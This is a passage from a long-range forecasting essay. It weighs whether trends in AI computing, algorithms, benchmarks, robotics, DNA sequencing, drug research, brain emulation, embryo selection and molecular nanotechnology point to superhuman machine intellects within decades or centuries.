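The contribution of algorithms is harder to measure. Researchers usually gauge it by how much less computing a newer method needs to reach the same performance. Using Meta's LLaMA models as reference points, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates that the computing needed falls by a factor of four or five each year. One of its 95% intervals for that factor runs from 1, which would mean no progress, to 10.

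Another problem is that better algorithms may depend on bigger computers. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, started from an earlier estimate that language models became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They tried to reproduce this gain by removing innovations from a small modern model and measuring the effect. Together, the changes they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain. They also trained models of various sizes using an older design, the LSTM, and the transformer, the design behind modern language models. The transformer needed about 8 times less computing than the LSTM to reach one level of performance, and 29 times less to reach a higher one.

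Part of what looks like a steady stream of better ideas comes from a couple of big ideas that help more as computing grows. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 88% of the gains they could account for, on a logarithmic scale, to the move to transformers and a better balance between model size and data. This estimate relies on a lot of extrapolation, since their transformers had at most 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), vastly fewer than leading models have. But if they're right, algorithmic progress will slow when growth in computing slows, instead of making up for it.

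Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built a model in which the two are linked like this. Performance Y depends on training computation C multiplied by an algorithmic factor A, which grows according to

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · E^λ

where E is the computation that researchers use for experiments, and λ and β are positive constants. If β is greater than 1, good ideas make the next ones harder to find. When computing has grown steadily for a while, A settles into growing in proportion to it. So does the length of task that an AI system can complete. If growth in computing halves, growth in task length halves too.

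They checked one part of this with two families of models, each using the same algorithms at several sizes. Task length rose with computation roughly as the model requires over about a 10,000-fold range, though it levelled off slightly at the top. Using OpenAI's spending plans, which imply a slowdown after about 2028, they projected that AI systems would first succeed half the time on month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029.

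The main assumption is that experiments need computers more than they need researchers. If AI systems could do much of the research and clever thinking could replace large experiments, progress might continue without more computing. A later section discusses this possibility.

Of the three causes of progress, spending will slow first, probably within about ten years. Chips might keep improving for a few decades with present technology, and for longer only if someone develops a replacement. Algorithms have no known limit, but nobody has shown that they can keep improving when computing doesn't.

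### Power and chip supply

Builders may run short of electricity or chips before physics or the size of the economy stops the growth. AI data centres had about 30 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025, comparable to the peak demand of New York State, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. The world generates about 3,500 gigawatts of electricity on average. If AI's capacity doubled every year, it would reach that level in about seven years.

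The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since, which is slower but still extremely fast. Larger sites also take longer to build. According to Epoch AI, xAI completed its first Colossus cluster in 122 days, but sites drawing more than a gigawatt usually take several years. Longer lead times mean builders have to commit money earlier, and investors may want to see revenue from one generation before paying for the next.

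Epoch AI studied four obstacles to continued growth through 2030: power, chip manufacturing, a shortage of training data, and what it calls the latency wall. This last limit exists because training steps must run in sequence, and each takes a minimum time however many chips share the work. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* concludes that growth will probably continue until then. It considers a loss of investor confidence, tight regulation, or a shortage of chips or energy the most credible reasons for a slowdown. This careful forecast covers only a few more years, so it has little bearing on 2050 and even less on 2200.

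### How capable are AI systems now?

The most useful measure for long-range forecasting is probably the *task horizon*, devised by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, most of them in software, and has AI systems attempt the same tasks. A system's task horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, at which it is expected to succeed half the time. From 2019 to 2025, this length doubled about every seven months.

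METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave GPT-4, released in 2023, a time horizon of about three and a half minutes. Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, reached 320 minutes. Horizons had doubled every 89 days since the start of 2024, although a later correction to METR's method cut recent horizons by up to 20%. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* extrapolated the trend to tasks of several hours by 2027 and several days by 2030. At a 50% success rate, METR's results had already passed the 2027 milestone.

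By May 2026, METR had put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. To find where a system starts to fail, METR needs plenty of tasks that are too hard for that system, and it has too few that take people several days. So the latest measurements can't show whether the trend is speeding up, slowing down or continuing as before.

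The measure has other weaknesses. A system that succeeds half the time at 16-hour tasks can't be left alone with a 16-hour job. Software tasks with clear instructions and automatic scoring also suit AI unusually well. Much of people's work depends on knowing a project's history or noticing that the instructions were wrong.

The Epoch Capabilities Index covers a wider range of tasks. It combines many benchmarks of different difficulty into one scale, so it can still rank models when some tests have become too easy. Epoch AI reports that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first "reasoning" models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without that kind of training. In September 2026 it gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a score of 167, up from 150 for GPT-5 thirteen months earlier.

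This is good evidence that progress in AI hasn't slowed yet. But a point on the index has no fixed meaning outside it. No score corresponds to an average person, let alone to superintelligence, so nobody can divide the remaining distance by 14 to get a date. The index also covers only what someone has turned into a benchmark.

FrontierMath Tier 4 shows how quickly a hard benchmark can become too easy. Epoch AI launched this set of research-level mathematics problems in July 2025, when the best system solved about 5% of them. Epoch AI (2025) reported a record of 19% that November. The Chinese outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026 and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved. Epoch AI declared the benchmark saturated 14 months after launching it.

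The rise from 5% to nearly 100% is too large to be explained by corrections to the problems, though the scores aren't perfectly comparable. Epoch AI found errors in many FrontierMath problems, and in June 2026 it replaced the original set of 50 with a corrected set of 43. A stronger reservation is that somebody else chose the problems, and each had a definite answer that a computer could check, whereas mathematicians also have to decide which questions are worth asking.

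All of these measures use tasks that people can already do, or at least check. This makes them reasonable guides to human-level AI in particular fields. They become less informative as systems approach the best human performance, because a superintelligence would get full marks on all of them and a much less capable system might too.

### Robots

Progress in machine reasoning doesn't carry over easily to movement. In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec observed that programmers could fairly easily get computers to play draughts or do well on intelligence tests, but could hardly give them a one-year-old's ability to see and move about. He attributed this difference, now called *Moravec's paradox*, to evolution. Animals have been refining sight and movement for hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning is so recent that humans are still bad at it. Walking is a hard problem that feels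 easy to us because we evolved to do it so well.

Recent results still fit the paradox. At the end of 2025, a few months before AI systems mastered research-level mathematics problems, the best entry in the BEHAVIOR Challenge scored about 26%. The contest sets robots 50 household tasks in simulation and gives partial credit for unfinished ones. Simulation is also easier than a real kitchen, which can't be reset after a mistake.

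Robots do better when the task hardly varies. Figure, an American company, reported in November 2025 that its humanoid robots had spent about 1,250 hours at a BMW factory and loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts onto a fixture for welding. The numbers are the company's own, and the robots repeated a single job, whereas a person on that production line could have learned a different one within hours.

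Brooks, who expects human-level AI to take centuries, argued in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025) that the data for general dexterity is missing. Many companies hope to train robots on videos of people using their hands, but videos don't record what the hands feel. A human hand has about 17,000 touch sensors, and people whose fingertips are numb become clumsy even when they can see well. Nobody has built up a record of touch comparable to the vast body of existing text that language models learned from.

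He also pointed out that a two-legged robot has to put a lot of energy into staying upright, and if it falls, that energy goes into whatever it hits. Weight grows with the cube of height, so a full-size robot is far more dangerous than a small one of the same shape. Brooks advised people to stay at least three metres away from a walking robot.

His argument about touch is a convincing reason to expect delay, but a less convincing reason to expect a delay of centuries. Engineers can put better sensors in robot hands and collect the data, and companies now have a strong financial reason to do so. Collecting the data is slow because each hour of practice takes a real robot an hour and wears out its parts. Progress is also slow because motors, gears and batteries don't double in quality every two years.

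A machine intellect doesn't need hands, but slow progress in robotics could delay superintelligence, because people still do most of the work of building power stations, data centres and chip factories.

### Decades, centuries or neither?

The model by Whitfill and colleagues allows a rough test of how much a slowdown would matter. In their data for OpenAI, the task horizon and the company's research computing grew at nearly the same rate. The test is how long the horizon would take to grow from 16 hours to 80,000 hours, roughly a whole working life, if this continues. That is a 5,000-fold increase, or a little over 12 doublings.

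| What drives growth in computing | Horizon doubles every | Time to reach 80,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Spending and chips both grow as they have recently | 7 months | 7 years |
| Spending stays flat, AI chips keep improving by 49% a year | 1.7 years | 21 years |
| Spending stays flat, chips improve by only 15% a year | 4.8 years | 59 years |

Even the slowest of these takes only decades. But each row requires about 5,000 times more computing, and the central estimate is that CMOS can improve by a further factor of 207. The remaining factor of 24 would have to come from more electricity, a different kind of chip, or algorithmic improvements that don't depend on more computing. If it all came from electricity, AI would need about 700 gigawatts, a fifth of what the world generates now, which would be difficult but not absurd. Without that factor of 24, the horizon would stop growing at about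 3,300 hours, or roughly a year and a half of full-time work.

These numbers are reliable only if the assumption behind them holds, and the data supporting it cover six years and four orders of magnitude. A system that could do a lifetime's worth of software work wouldn't necessarily be a superintelligence, though it is hard to believe it would be far from one.

The record therefore supports a forecast of decades better than one of centuries for AI that matches people at mental work where somebody can check the results. It doesn't support any particular decade, because the fastest trends depend on spending that has to slow down, and the best measurements have reached the top of their range. The record is much weaker evidence about superintelligence, because none of the trends measures how far away it is. Someone can still defend a wait of centuries, but no longer by citing a shortage of computing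 power. They have to argue that progress will stall when spending does, or that the remaining difficulty lies in abilities no benchmark yet measures. A long wait is much easier to defend in robotics.

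## Has biotechnology kept its pace, and would it bring machine intellects closer?

Some of biotechnology's tools have improved much faster than computer chips, yet a dollar of drug research bought only about a hundredth as many new drugs in 2010 as in 1950. Forecasters who assume continued innovation in biotechnology therefore have to specify which part of the field they mean. Brain mapping and human genetics are the two parts that matter most for machine intellects.

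### Reading and writing DNA

The best-known record of progress in biotechnology is the cost of reading DNA. The US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) has collected it since 2001 from the sequencing centres it funds, and Wetterstrand and LoTempio, in *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve*, give the whole series. The cost of sequencing a human genome fell from $95.3 million in September 2001 to $562 in May 2022. That is roughly a 170,000-fold fall, or a halving about every 14 months, but the pace was very uneven:

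| Period | Cost at start | Cost at end | Time to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2001 to October 2007 | $95.3 million | $7.1 million | 20 months |
| October 2007 to January 2012 | $7.1 million | $7,666 | 5 months |
| January 2012 to January 2015 | $7,666 | $3,970 | 3 years |
| January to October 2015 | $3,970 | $1,245 | 5 months |
| October 2015 to August 2019 | $1,245 | $1,392 | no fall |
| August 2019 to May 2022 | $1,392 | $562 | 2 years |

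Both fast periods followed a change of machine. In January 2008 the centres began reporting costs for second-generation machines, which read huge numbers of short fragments in parallel, and in 2015 Illumina's X Ten system brought the cost down to little more than $1,000.

Extrapolating in January 2012 from the previous four years would have predicted a $60 genome by January 2015, when the actual cost was nearly $4,000. But extrapolating in 2007 from the slower trend since 2001 would have predicted a cost of about $14,000 in 2022, 25 times the actual cost. Four to six years of data gave a poor forecast in both cases, as Farmer and Lafond's formula would suggest.

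According to NHGRI's *Cost Categories*, the series covers labour, chemicals and machines, but leaves out most of the work of analysing the results. Since 2008 it has also assumed that the centres can compare each new genome with an existing reference, which is easier than assembling one from scratch.

Writing DNA has become cheaper much more slowly than reading it. The Centre for Future Generations' *Emerging biotech atlas part two* reports that some companies read a whole genome for €100 to €200, but that synthesis still costs €0.10 to €0.30 per nucleotide, or letter of the code. GenScript, a large supplier, gave its 2014 price for genes as $0.34 per base pair. Rob Carlson, who has long tracked these prices, argued in *On DNA and Transistors* that half of that was more reasonable as a price per base. Elegen (2026) advertised synthetic DNA from $0.07 per base pair in January 2026. These prices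 suggest a halving every five to nine years, though they come from different companies selling different products. At Elegen's lowest price, the DNA for one human genome would cost about $210 million, not including the cost of joining the pieces together.

DNA synthesis may be improving faster than this in unpublished work. Carlson's *DNA Synthesis and Sequencing Costs and Productivity for 2025* (2025) mentions claimed prices of $0.00001 to $0.001 per base for short fragments made on arrays, but he found them hard to establish. He also noted that no company had released a new synthesis instrument, or relevant performance figures, since 2008.

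### Eroom's law

Drug companies adopted sequencing and many other improved tools, but their research became less productive. In *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*, Scannell counts the new drugs the US Food and Drug Administration approved per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of industry research. The number fell roughly a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010, or by half about every nine years. He and his colleagues called this trend Eroom's law, after "Moore" spelled backwards.

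The number of drug approvals stayed at around 20 to 30 a year until about 2010, while research spending rose greatly. CBO's *Research and Development in the Pharmaceutical Industry*, an analysis for the US Congress, puts the industry's research spending at $83 billion in 2019, about ten times the yearly figure in the 1980s, adjusted for inflation.

Scannell argues that successful drugs make later ones harder to develop. When a drug's patent expires, it works as well as ever but often costs a tenth as much as a new branded drug, and any new drug for the same disease has to compete with it. Generic drugs rose from about a third of US prescriptions in 1994 to over 90% today. Companies therefore turn to diseases that research has repeatedly failed to treat, such as advanced Alzheimer's and some cancers.

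Scannell puts particular weight on the laboratory models that researchers use to choose drugs, such as infected mice or cultured cells. Animal experiments were good at predicting which antibiotics and blood-pressure drugs would help people, but the good drugs that resulted removed most of the commercial reason to look for more. Laboratory models predict badly for most of the diseases that remain. Another possible cause is that doctors no longer experiment on patients as they did in the 1950s and 1960s, in ways that nobody would now accept but that may have been extremely productive. Scannell doubts that chemists are running out of compounds to try, since the number of possible ones is practically infinite.

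The steep fall ended around 2010. CBO counted 60% more approvals in the 2010s than in the decade before, and approvals per dollar rose modestly. But the new drugs have fewer eligible patients on average, partly because companies now develop more treatments for rare diseases. *The pharmaceutical productivity gap* (2024), a review of the 200 largest drug companies and more than 80,000 clinical trials, found that research efficiency had recently stabilised but had not improved in a sustained way.

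The recovery is fragile because one class of drug accounts for most of the improvement in financial returns. Deloitte's *Sixteen Years of Watching the Needle Move* tracks the return that large companies can expect on drugs in late development. It fell from 10.1% in 2010 to 1.2% in 2022, then rose to 7.0% in 2025. Without GLP-1 drugs, the class behind the recent treatments for obesity, the 2025 figure would be 2.9%.

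### Why better tools may not give better results

Cheaper tools let researchers test more candidates, but this helps little if the tests pick the wrong ones. Suppose researchers test *n* possible drugs on a laboratory model and give the best scorer to patients. If scores and benefits both follow a bell curve, the expected benefit of the chosen drug is

*r* × *i*(*n*)

standard deviations above the average candidate. Here *r* is the correlation between a drug's laboratory score and its benefit to patients, and *i*(*n*) is how far the best of *n* random draws is expected to be above the average.

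The second quantity grows very slowly, from 3.24 for a thousand candidates to 4.86 for a million. If *r* is 0.5, testing a thousand candidates gives an expected benefit of 1.62. If researchers later test a million candidates for a harder disease, where *r* is only 0.3, the expected benefit falls to 1.46, even though they test a thousand times as many drugs. These values of *r* are only illustrative, but they show why Scannell thinks a model's predictive accuracy usually matters more than testing hundreds of times as many drugs.

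Some steps in drug development can't be sped up much. Patients have to take a drug long enough to show whether it works, and Deloitte found that the last major stage of clinical trials took 12% longer in 2024.

For a century-scale forecast, a fast-improving tool is good evidence of progress only if it addresses the main difficulty. Brain emulation has a similar problem, because researchers are getting better at mapping brains much faster than they are learning to turn the maps into working models.

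### Scanning, tracing and simulating

Chalmers's argument for human-level AI relied mainly on whole brain emulation. In a 2008 roadmap, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom divided the task into scanning a brain, interpreting the scans and simulating the result. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, reviewed the progress since then. The usual process goes like this:

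1. *Scanning.* Researchers chemically preserve a dead brain, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope.
2. *Tracing.* Software follows each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a *connectome*, a map of the neurons and the synapses between them.
3. *Simulation.* Programmers write equations for how each neuron responds to its inputs, then adjust the settings until the model behaves like recordings from living animals.

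In 2024 researchers published a connectome of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. The largest dense map of mouse brain, published in 2025, covers a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, or about 0.2% of the whole brain. It contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses detected by software, but people have proofread only a small fraction of the neurons. The largest human sample is about the same size, which is 0.00007% of a human brain, and researchers have fully proofread 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons.

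Tracing neurons is getting cheaper. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the first connectome, of the roundworm *C. elegans* in 1986, cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money, compared with about $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish. The cost per neuron has therefore halved roughly every five years, a much slower decline than in DNA sequencing.

### Why a wiring diagram is not a working model

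The worm *C. elegans* has only about 300 neurons, and biologists have had its wiring diagram for 40 years. They can now reproduce some of its behaviours in a simulated body, but nobody has a complete working emulation. Critics of brain emulation often cite this, with some justification.

A connectome shows which neurons connect, but not how readily each one fires or how strongly it affects its neighbours. Both depend on molecules such as receptors and ion channels, and electron microscopes reveal very little about them. Hormones and other chemical signals also change how whole circuits behave, and learning changes the connections. Nobody knows which of these details an emulation can leave out.

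Researchers could set many of the missing values by recording every neuron in a living brain, but no one has done this for any animal. The best recordings of *C. elegans* cover about half its neurons for a few minutes, partly because the worm moves and twists too much for current software to follow. In a mammal, most neurons are too deep for a microscope to see, and electrodes damage the tissue they enter. Researchers can spend years scanning a dead brain, so mapping should keep getting ahead of recording. Zanichelli and colleagues propose learning how structure determines activity in small animals, where researchers can measure both, and using this to fill in the gaps for mammals. This seems sensible, but nobody knows whether it will work.

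A fruit-fly model from 2024 shows how much brain simulations still lack. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* describes the model, which came from the University of California, Berkeley, and used the real connectome. When researchers fed it simulated sugar signals, its neurons responded much as a real fly's do. But the researchers had silenced most of the virtual brain, and the model couldn't fly, learn or court a mate.

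At Fudan University in China, another team simulated all 86 billion neurons of a human brain on 14,000 graphics chips. The simulation ran at 1/120th of normal speed for about five minutes of brain time. The team had to guess the wiring from an MRI scan far too coarse to show individual cells, and it gave each neuron only a tenth to a fifth of the synapses it should have. Given these gaps, there is no reason to expect the simulation to think like a human brain.

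Computing power isn't the main obstacle to brain emulation. Schons estimates that a simple model of a mouse brain would need about 20 current chips and a human one about 20,000, although the chips would spend much of their time moving data. This weakens forecasts, such as Kurzweil's, that predict when emulation will arrive largely from the growth of computing.

### What would a mouse or a human brain cost?

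Estimates for mapping a whole mouse brain have fallen substantially in three years. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that the work could take 17 years. Schons reports that the imaging would have cost $200 to $300 million and the human proofreading $7 to $21 billion.

Google has since released PATHFINDER, a program that Schons says cuts human proofreading about 80-fold. If that saving held across a whole mouse brain, proofreading would cost about $90 to $260 million. Another technique swells brain tissue with a polymer so researchers can see synapses with ordinary light microscopes and use coloured labels to tell neurons apart.

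Schons, who led the work on the 2025 report, now gives these figures:

| | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 70 million | 86 billion |
| First complete map | low hundreds of millions of dollars | about $100 billion |
| First convincing emulation | about $1 billion, in the 2030s | tens of billions of dollars, by the late 2040s |
| Possible delay | 10 years | 20 to 50 years |

He calls the emulation figures optimistic and says that costs could easily be ten times higher. The figures also depend on researchers first succeeding with a brain of under a million neurons, such as a fly's, which he expects in three to eight years. The human figures are not quite consistent, since the emulation is supposed to cost less than the map it needs. He calculated the map's cost at today's equipment prices, so the cheaper emulation must depend on those prices falling.

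The past trend gives a later date. To map a human brain for about a billion dollars, the cost would have to fall to about one cent per neuron. Proofreading a rodent neuron currently costs around $1,000. If costs kept halving every five years or so, that 100,000-fold drop would take about 85 years, and the map would be affordable around 2110. Automated proofreading could well cut costs suddenly, as new machines did for sequencing in 2008. But even with an affordable map, researchers would still have to find the right settings for the neurons.

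Researchers in the latest AI Impacts survey expect even odds of high-level machine intelligence by 2042, earlier than even Schons's optimistic date. If they are roughly right, other kinds of AI will probably arrive before emulations do. For a century-scale forecast, emulation matters more as a second route in case machine learning stalls. With Schons's longest delay, a human emulation would arrive around 2100, two centuries before Chalmers's rough outer date of 2300. Funding may matter as much as time, because Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation.

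Chalmers acknowledged that an emulation would be only a starting point for superintelligence. The first emulations probably won't be copies of particular people, since researchers will have to combine data from many brains.

### Could genetics produce better AI researchers?

People could also use biotechnology to make researchers more intelligent. The simplest method is embryo selection, in which parents who use IVF would have several embryos tested and choose the one whose genes predict the highest intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom, in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014), calculated how much this could raise intelligence.

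Their calculation has the same form as the one for choosing drugs. The expected gain over an average embryo is *r* × *i*(*n*) × 7.5 IQ points, where *n* is the number of embryos and *r* is now the accuracy of the genetic prediction. The 7.5 is the standard deviation of the genetic differences among siblings, on the assumption that genes with simple additive effects account for half the variation in IQ. Perfect prediction, with *r* equal to 1, gives the maximum gains:

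| Embryos to choose from | Maximum gain in IQ points |
|---|---|
| 2 | 4.2 |
| 10 | 11.5 |
| 100 | 18.8 |
| 1,000 | 24.3 |

Predicting IQ from an embryo's genes is far from perfect. *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (Karavani et al., 2019) estimated that selecting embryos with the technology of the time would yield an average gain of only about 2.5 IQ points.

Howe and colleagues (2022) later studied about 178,000 siblings and found that genetic associations with cognitive ability and education were weaker within families than in the general population. Parents provide a home as well as genes, so a gene can appear to raise test scores when part of the effect comes from the parents' circumstances. Siblings share the same parents, so that part of a genetic prediction doesn't help in choosing between them. Larger studies should improve the predictions, so 2.5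 points isn't a permanent limit, but 11.5 points from ten embryos looks much further off than it did in 2014.

Bigger gains would require repeated selection. Shulman and Bostrom considered making eggs and sperm from the stem cells of selected embryos, combining them into new embryos and selecting again, without waiting for each generation to grow up. They estimated that five rounds of choosing one embryo in ten could raise IQ by up to about 65 points. No clinic can do this. A predictor based on ordinary people would also become less reliable as the embryos' genes became more unusual.

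However well selection works, the children still have to grow up, and a child born in 2027 would probably finish a doctorate in the mid-2050s. Without the stem-cell method, five generations of selection would take well over a century.

The effect on research could be larger than the average gain suggests, because a small shift in the average has a large effect at the extremes. On a standard IQ scale, an 11.5-point gain would make a child about nine times as likely to score above 145, and a 2.5-point gain about 1.7 times as likely. But if parents used selection for one birth in a hundred, the number of people above 145 would rise by only about 8% with the larger gain and 0.7% with the smaller one.

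Even the larger increase is less than one year's growth in the number of AI researchers, which Davidson puts at 11% a year. IQ is also only part of what makes a good researcher. So embryo selection is very unlikely to affect whether superintelligence arrives by 2060. It could matter more if AI research is still unfinished in 2150, because several generations of selected people might have worked on it by then.

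## Has nanotechnology kept its pace, and does the forecast need it?

Chipmakers now mass-produce devices with parts about ten nanometres wide, but progress towards the programmable molecular machines that forecasters imagined in the 1980s has been slow, and nobody has built one. Most century-scale forecasts don't need them, because ordinary chips could probably support machine intellects.

### One word for two technologies

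In the mid-1980s the engineer Eric Drexler popularised the word "nanotechnology" for machines that would build things molecule by molecule. Others soon stretched it to cover coatings, carbon nanotubes and computer chips. The New Atlantis' *The Nanotechnology Revolution* calls this the word's "strange dual meaning". Drexler eventually renamed his own goal "molecular manufacturing", and later "atomically precise manufacturing".

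The two technologies are less alike than their shared name suggests. A copper wire ten nanometres wide is still about 40 atoms across, and the factory that makes it doesn't control where each atom goes.

### Drexler's assemblers

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Drexler started from the fact that cells already contain programmable molecular machines. A ribosome reads instructions from a strand of RNA and joins amino acids in the specified order. Drexler expected engineers to design new proteins first, then use them to build machines out of tougher materials. These would include *assemblers*, which would hold reactive molecules against an exact spot on a workpiece until they bonded.

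Assemblers would have to copy themselves to make anything large, because one alone would be too slow. A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10^25 atoms, so an arm that placed a million atoms a second would take more than a trillion years. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* reproduces Drexler's estimate that a replicator of a billion atoms could copy itself in about a thousand seconds. If every copy did the same, the replicators would together weigh a kilogram in less than 16 hours.

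Drexler, in *Nanosystems* (1992), gave the idea a much more technical treatment and moved the work into tiny factories, with conveyors and fixed arms that assemble small parts into larger ones. According to GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, he considers his analysis of small, mobile assemblers less certain than his analysis of factories. Rintamaki (2024), in *A Technical Review of Nanosystems*, lists what Drexler thought such systems could do:

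- place molecules to within about 0.1 nanometres, at more than a million operations a second for each device
- assemble a kilogram of products in under three hours
- perform 10^16 computer instructions a second for each watt
- remove about 100 kilowatts of heat from a cubic centimetre of machinery

Together, the last two figures imply 10^21 instructions a second in a device the size of a sugar cube. If an instruction is roughly equivalent to one operation on an AI chip, that is about two-thirds of the raw computing power of Colossus 2. Each logic gate would release less than 10^−21 joules, which is below Landauer's minimum for erasing a bit at room temperature, so the gates would mostly have to avoid erasing information.

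Drexler also expected molecular machines to study the brain "cell by cell and molecule by molecule", so that engineers could copy its structure without understanding how it thinks. He thought the copy would run about a million times faster than a brain, because electronic signals travel that much faster than nerve signals. He imagined a block of sapphire the size of a coffee mug that drew 15 megawatts and did a year of an engineer's work every ten seconds.

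This shortcut mattered to his forecast because molecular machines offered a route to machine intellects that avoided the part he was least sure about, programming a true AI. He thought such programming would require new science, which put it "beyond firm projection", but he considered assemblers a matter of engineering.

### The argument with Smalley

In *Scientific American* in 2001, the chemist Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel prize for discovering the carbon molecules called fullerenes, asked how soon anyone would see Drexler's nanometre-scale robots and answered "never". He argued that the manipulators needed to control every atom in a reaction would not fit into such a small space ("fat fingers"), and that atoms would stick to the manipulators instead of coming off ("sticky fingers").

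Drexler and Smalley continued the argument in four letters, which Baum (2003) introduced in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. He said his machines would position whole reactive molecules, much as enzymes and ribosomes do, and that the atoms in these molecules stay bonded to their neighbours during a reaction.

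Smalley then changed his argument. If assemblers work like enzymes, he said, they need water, and machinery that works in water can't make silicon, steel or most of the other materials that modern technology uses. If they don't need water, he said, Drexler had to explain a kind of chemistry that had eluded chemists for centuries.

Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes. Conveyors and arms would bring the reactants together in a dry environment, and holding them in the right position would speed up the wanted reaction and prevent most unwanted ones. Smalley replied that pushing two molecules together produces a reaction, but usually the wrong one, and that he had seen no convincing argument that more than "a very, very short list" of reactions would work reliably.

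I think Drexler won the argument about fingers and water but didn't settle the one about the list. Rintamaki describes an experiment, published the same year, in which a Japanese group used a microscope tip to pick up single silicon atoms and put them back, in a vacuum at 78 kelvin. This counts against Smalley's view that controlled chemistry needs a liquid. But moving silicon atoms on a silicon surface is only one item on the long list Drexler needed.

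The physicist Philip Moriarty, who later received British funding for experiments of this kind, came to a similar view. In IEEE Spectrum's *Research on Molecular Mechanosynthesis is Progressing Slowly*, he said that Smalley had misunderstood key aspects of the proposal. But Moriarty also said he had never seen why a scheme designed around carefully chosen materials should extend to practically all others.

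### Errors, shaking and stickiness

The US Congress asked for an official judgement, and the National Research Council gave it in *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006). The committee found that molecules can certainly assemble themselves into materials and simple devices, but that errors limit how complicated the result can be. If each part has a one-in-a-thousand chance of joining wrongly, a device with a thousand parts comes out perfect about 37% of the time, and one with ten thousand parts less than once in 20,000 attempts.

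Cells avoid this problem by checking for errors. Drexler pointed out that some DNA-copying machinery makes fewer than one error in 10^11 operations. At that rate, only about 1% of machines with a billion parts would contain a mistake. So high accuracy is physically possible, although a DNA-copying enzyme selects from only four building blocks.

The committee declined to say whether Drexler's factories could work. It accepted that his calculations used established science, but the tools needed to build the machines didn't exist, and showing that a structure would be stable doesn't show how to make it. It concluded that nobody could reliably predict the speed, error rate or efficiency that such systems would eventually reach. It compared the work to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 study of space rockets, a fairly favorable comparison because such rockets did eventually fly.

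The physicist Richard Jones raised objections about the conditions inside such machines. The Kurzweil Library's *The future of nanotechnology* (2004) summarises three of them:

- *Viscosity.* At this scale, liquids resist motion so strongly that a moving part has almost no momentum, and swimming through water is like swimming through treacle.
- *Brownian motion.* Heat makes every part shake constantly.
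- *Surface forces.* Small parts have a lot of surface for their volume, so they tend to stick together.

In *The future of nanotechnology*, Jones thought supporters of Drexler's rigid machines had underestimated the difficulty, though he didn't claim the machines would break the laws of physics. He preferred soft machines, made from biological parts or on biological principles, that exploit the shaking instead of resisting it.

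The effect of the shaking is easy to calculate. A part held by a spring of stiffness *s* wanders from its intended position by a typical distance of

√(*kT*/*s*)

where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature. At room temperature, a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre gives about 0.02 nanometres, a small fraction of the distance between bonded atoms in diamond (0.15 nanometres). A stiffness of 0.1 gives 0.2 nanometres, enough to put a molecule in the wrong place. This is why Drexler wanted to build with diamond-like materials, and why protein, which is much floppier, was only a first step for him.

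Stiffness helps less with the stickiness, and it doesn't help at all with building the first diamond machine without already having one. In response to a later article by Jones, Freitas and Merkle (2008) wrote in *Research challenges for the diamondoid mechanosynthesis path to advanced nanotechnology* that several of his points were well-known research challenges and "not showstoppers". They may be right, but only experiments can show whether they are.

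### What people have actually built

*Atom placement.* In 1990 Don Eigler's team at IBM used the extremely sharp tip of a scanning tunnelling microscope to spell the company's name with 35 xenon atoms. The surface had to be about 4 degrees above absolute zero. In 2016 researchers at Delft in the Netherlands stored a kilobyte in the positions of about 8,000 chlorine atoms on copper. If the number of atoms kept growing at that rate, it would reach the billion in Drexler's replicator around 2070. But both results are flat patterns, while a replicator is a working machine in three dimensions.

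Other groups remove single hydrogen atoms from a silicon surface and put phosphorus atoms in the gaps. The National Research Council noted that these patterns survive at room temperature, unlike most early patterns of placed atoms. The Australian company Silicon Quantum Computing has since used the technique to build working devices, and in 2025 its researchers reported an 11-qubit quantum processor based on a handful of phosphorus atoms. The processor is probably the most useful product of atom placement so far, but a large external machine made it and it can't make anything itself.

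In 2006 Paul Rothemund used a method called DNA origami to fold a long strand of viral DNA into shapes about 100 nanometres across, with some 200 short strands as staples. The shapes form by themselves in enormous numbers, which atom placement can't match, but they contain mistakes. Maximilian Strauss and colleagues found in 2018 that the chance that a given staple was present ranged from 48% at the edges to 95% in the centre. DNA is also soft, so it works better as a scaffold than as a robot arm.

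The chemists who pioneered synthetic molecular machines won the 2016 Nobel prize. Ben Feringa's group has made a molecular motor that can turn 12 million times a second, but it only spins. Machines that build things are far slower. In 2013 David Leigh's team at Manchester made a ring-shaped molecule that travels along a track and joins amino acids in order, as a ribosome does. It took about 12 hours to add each amino acid.

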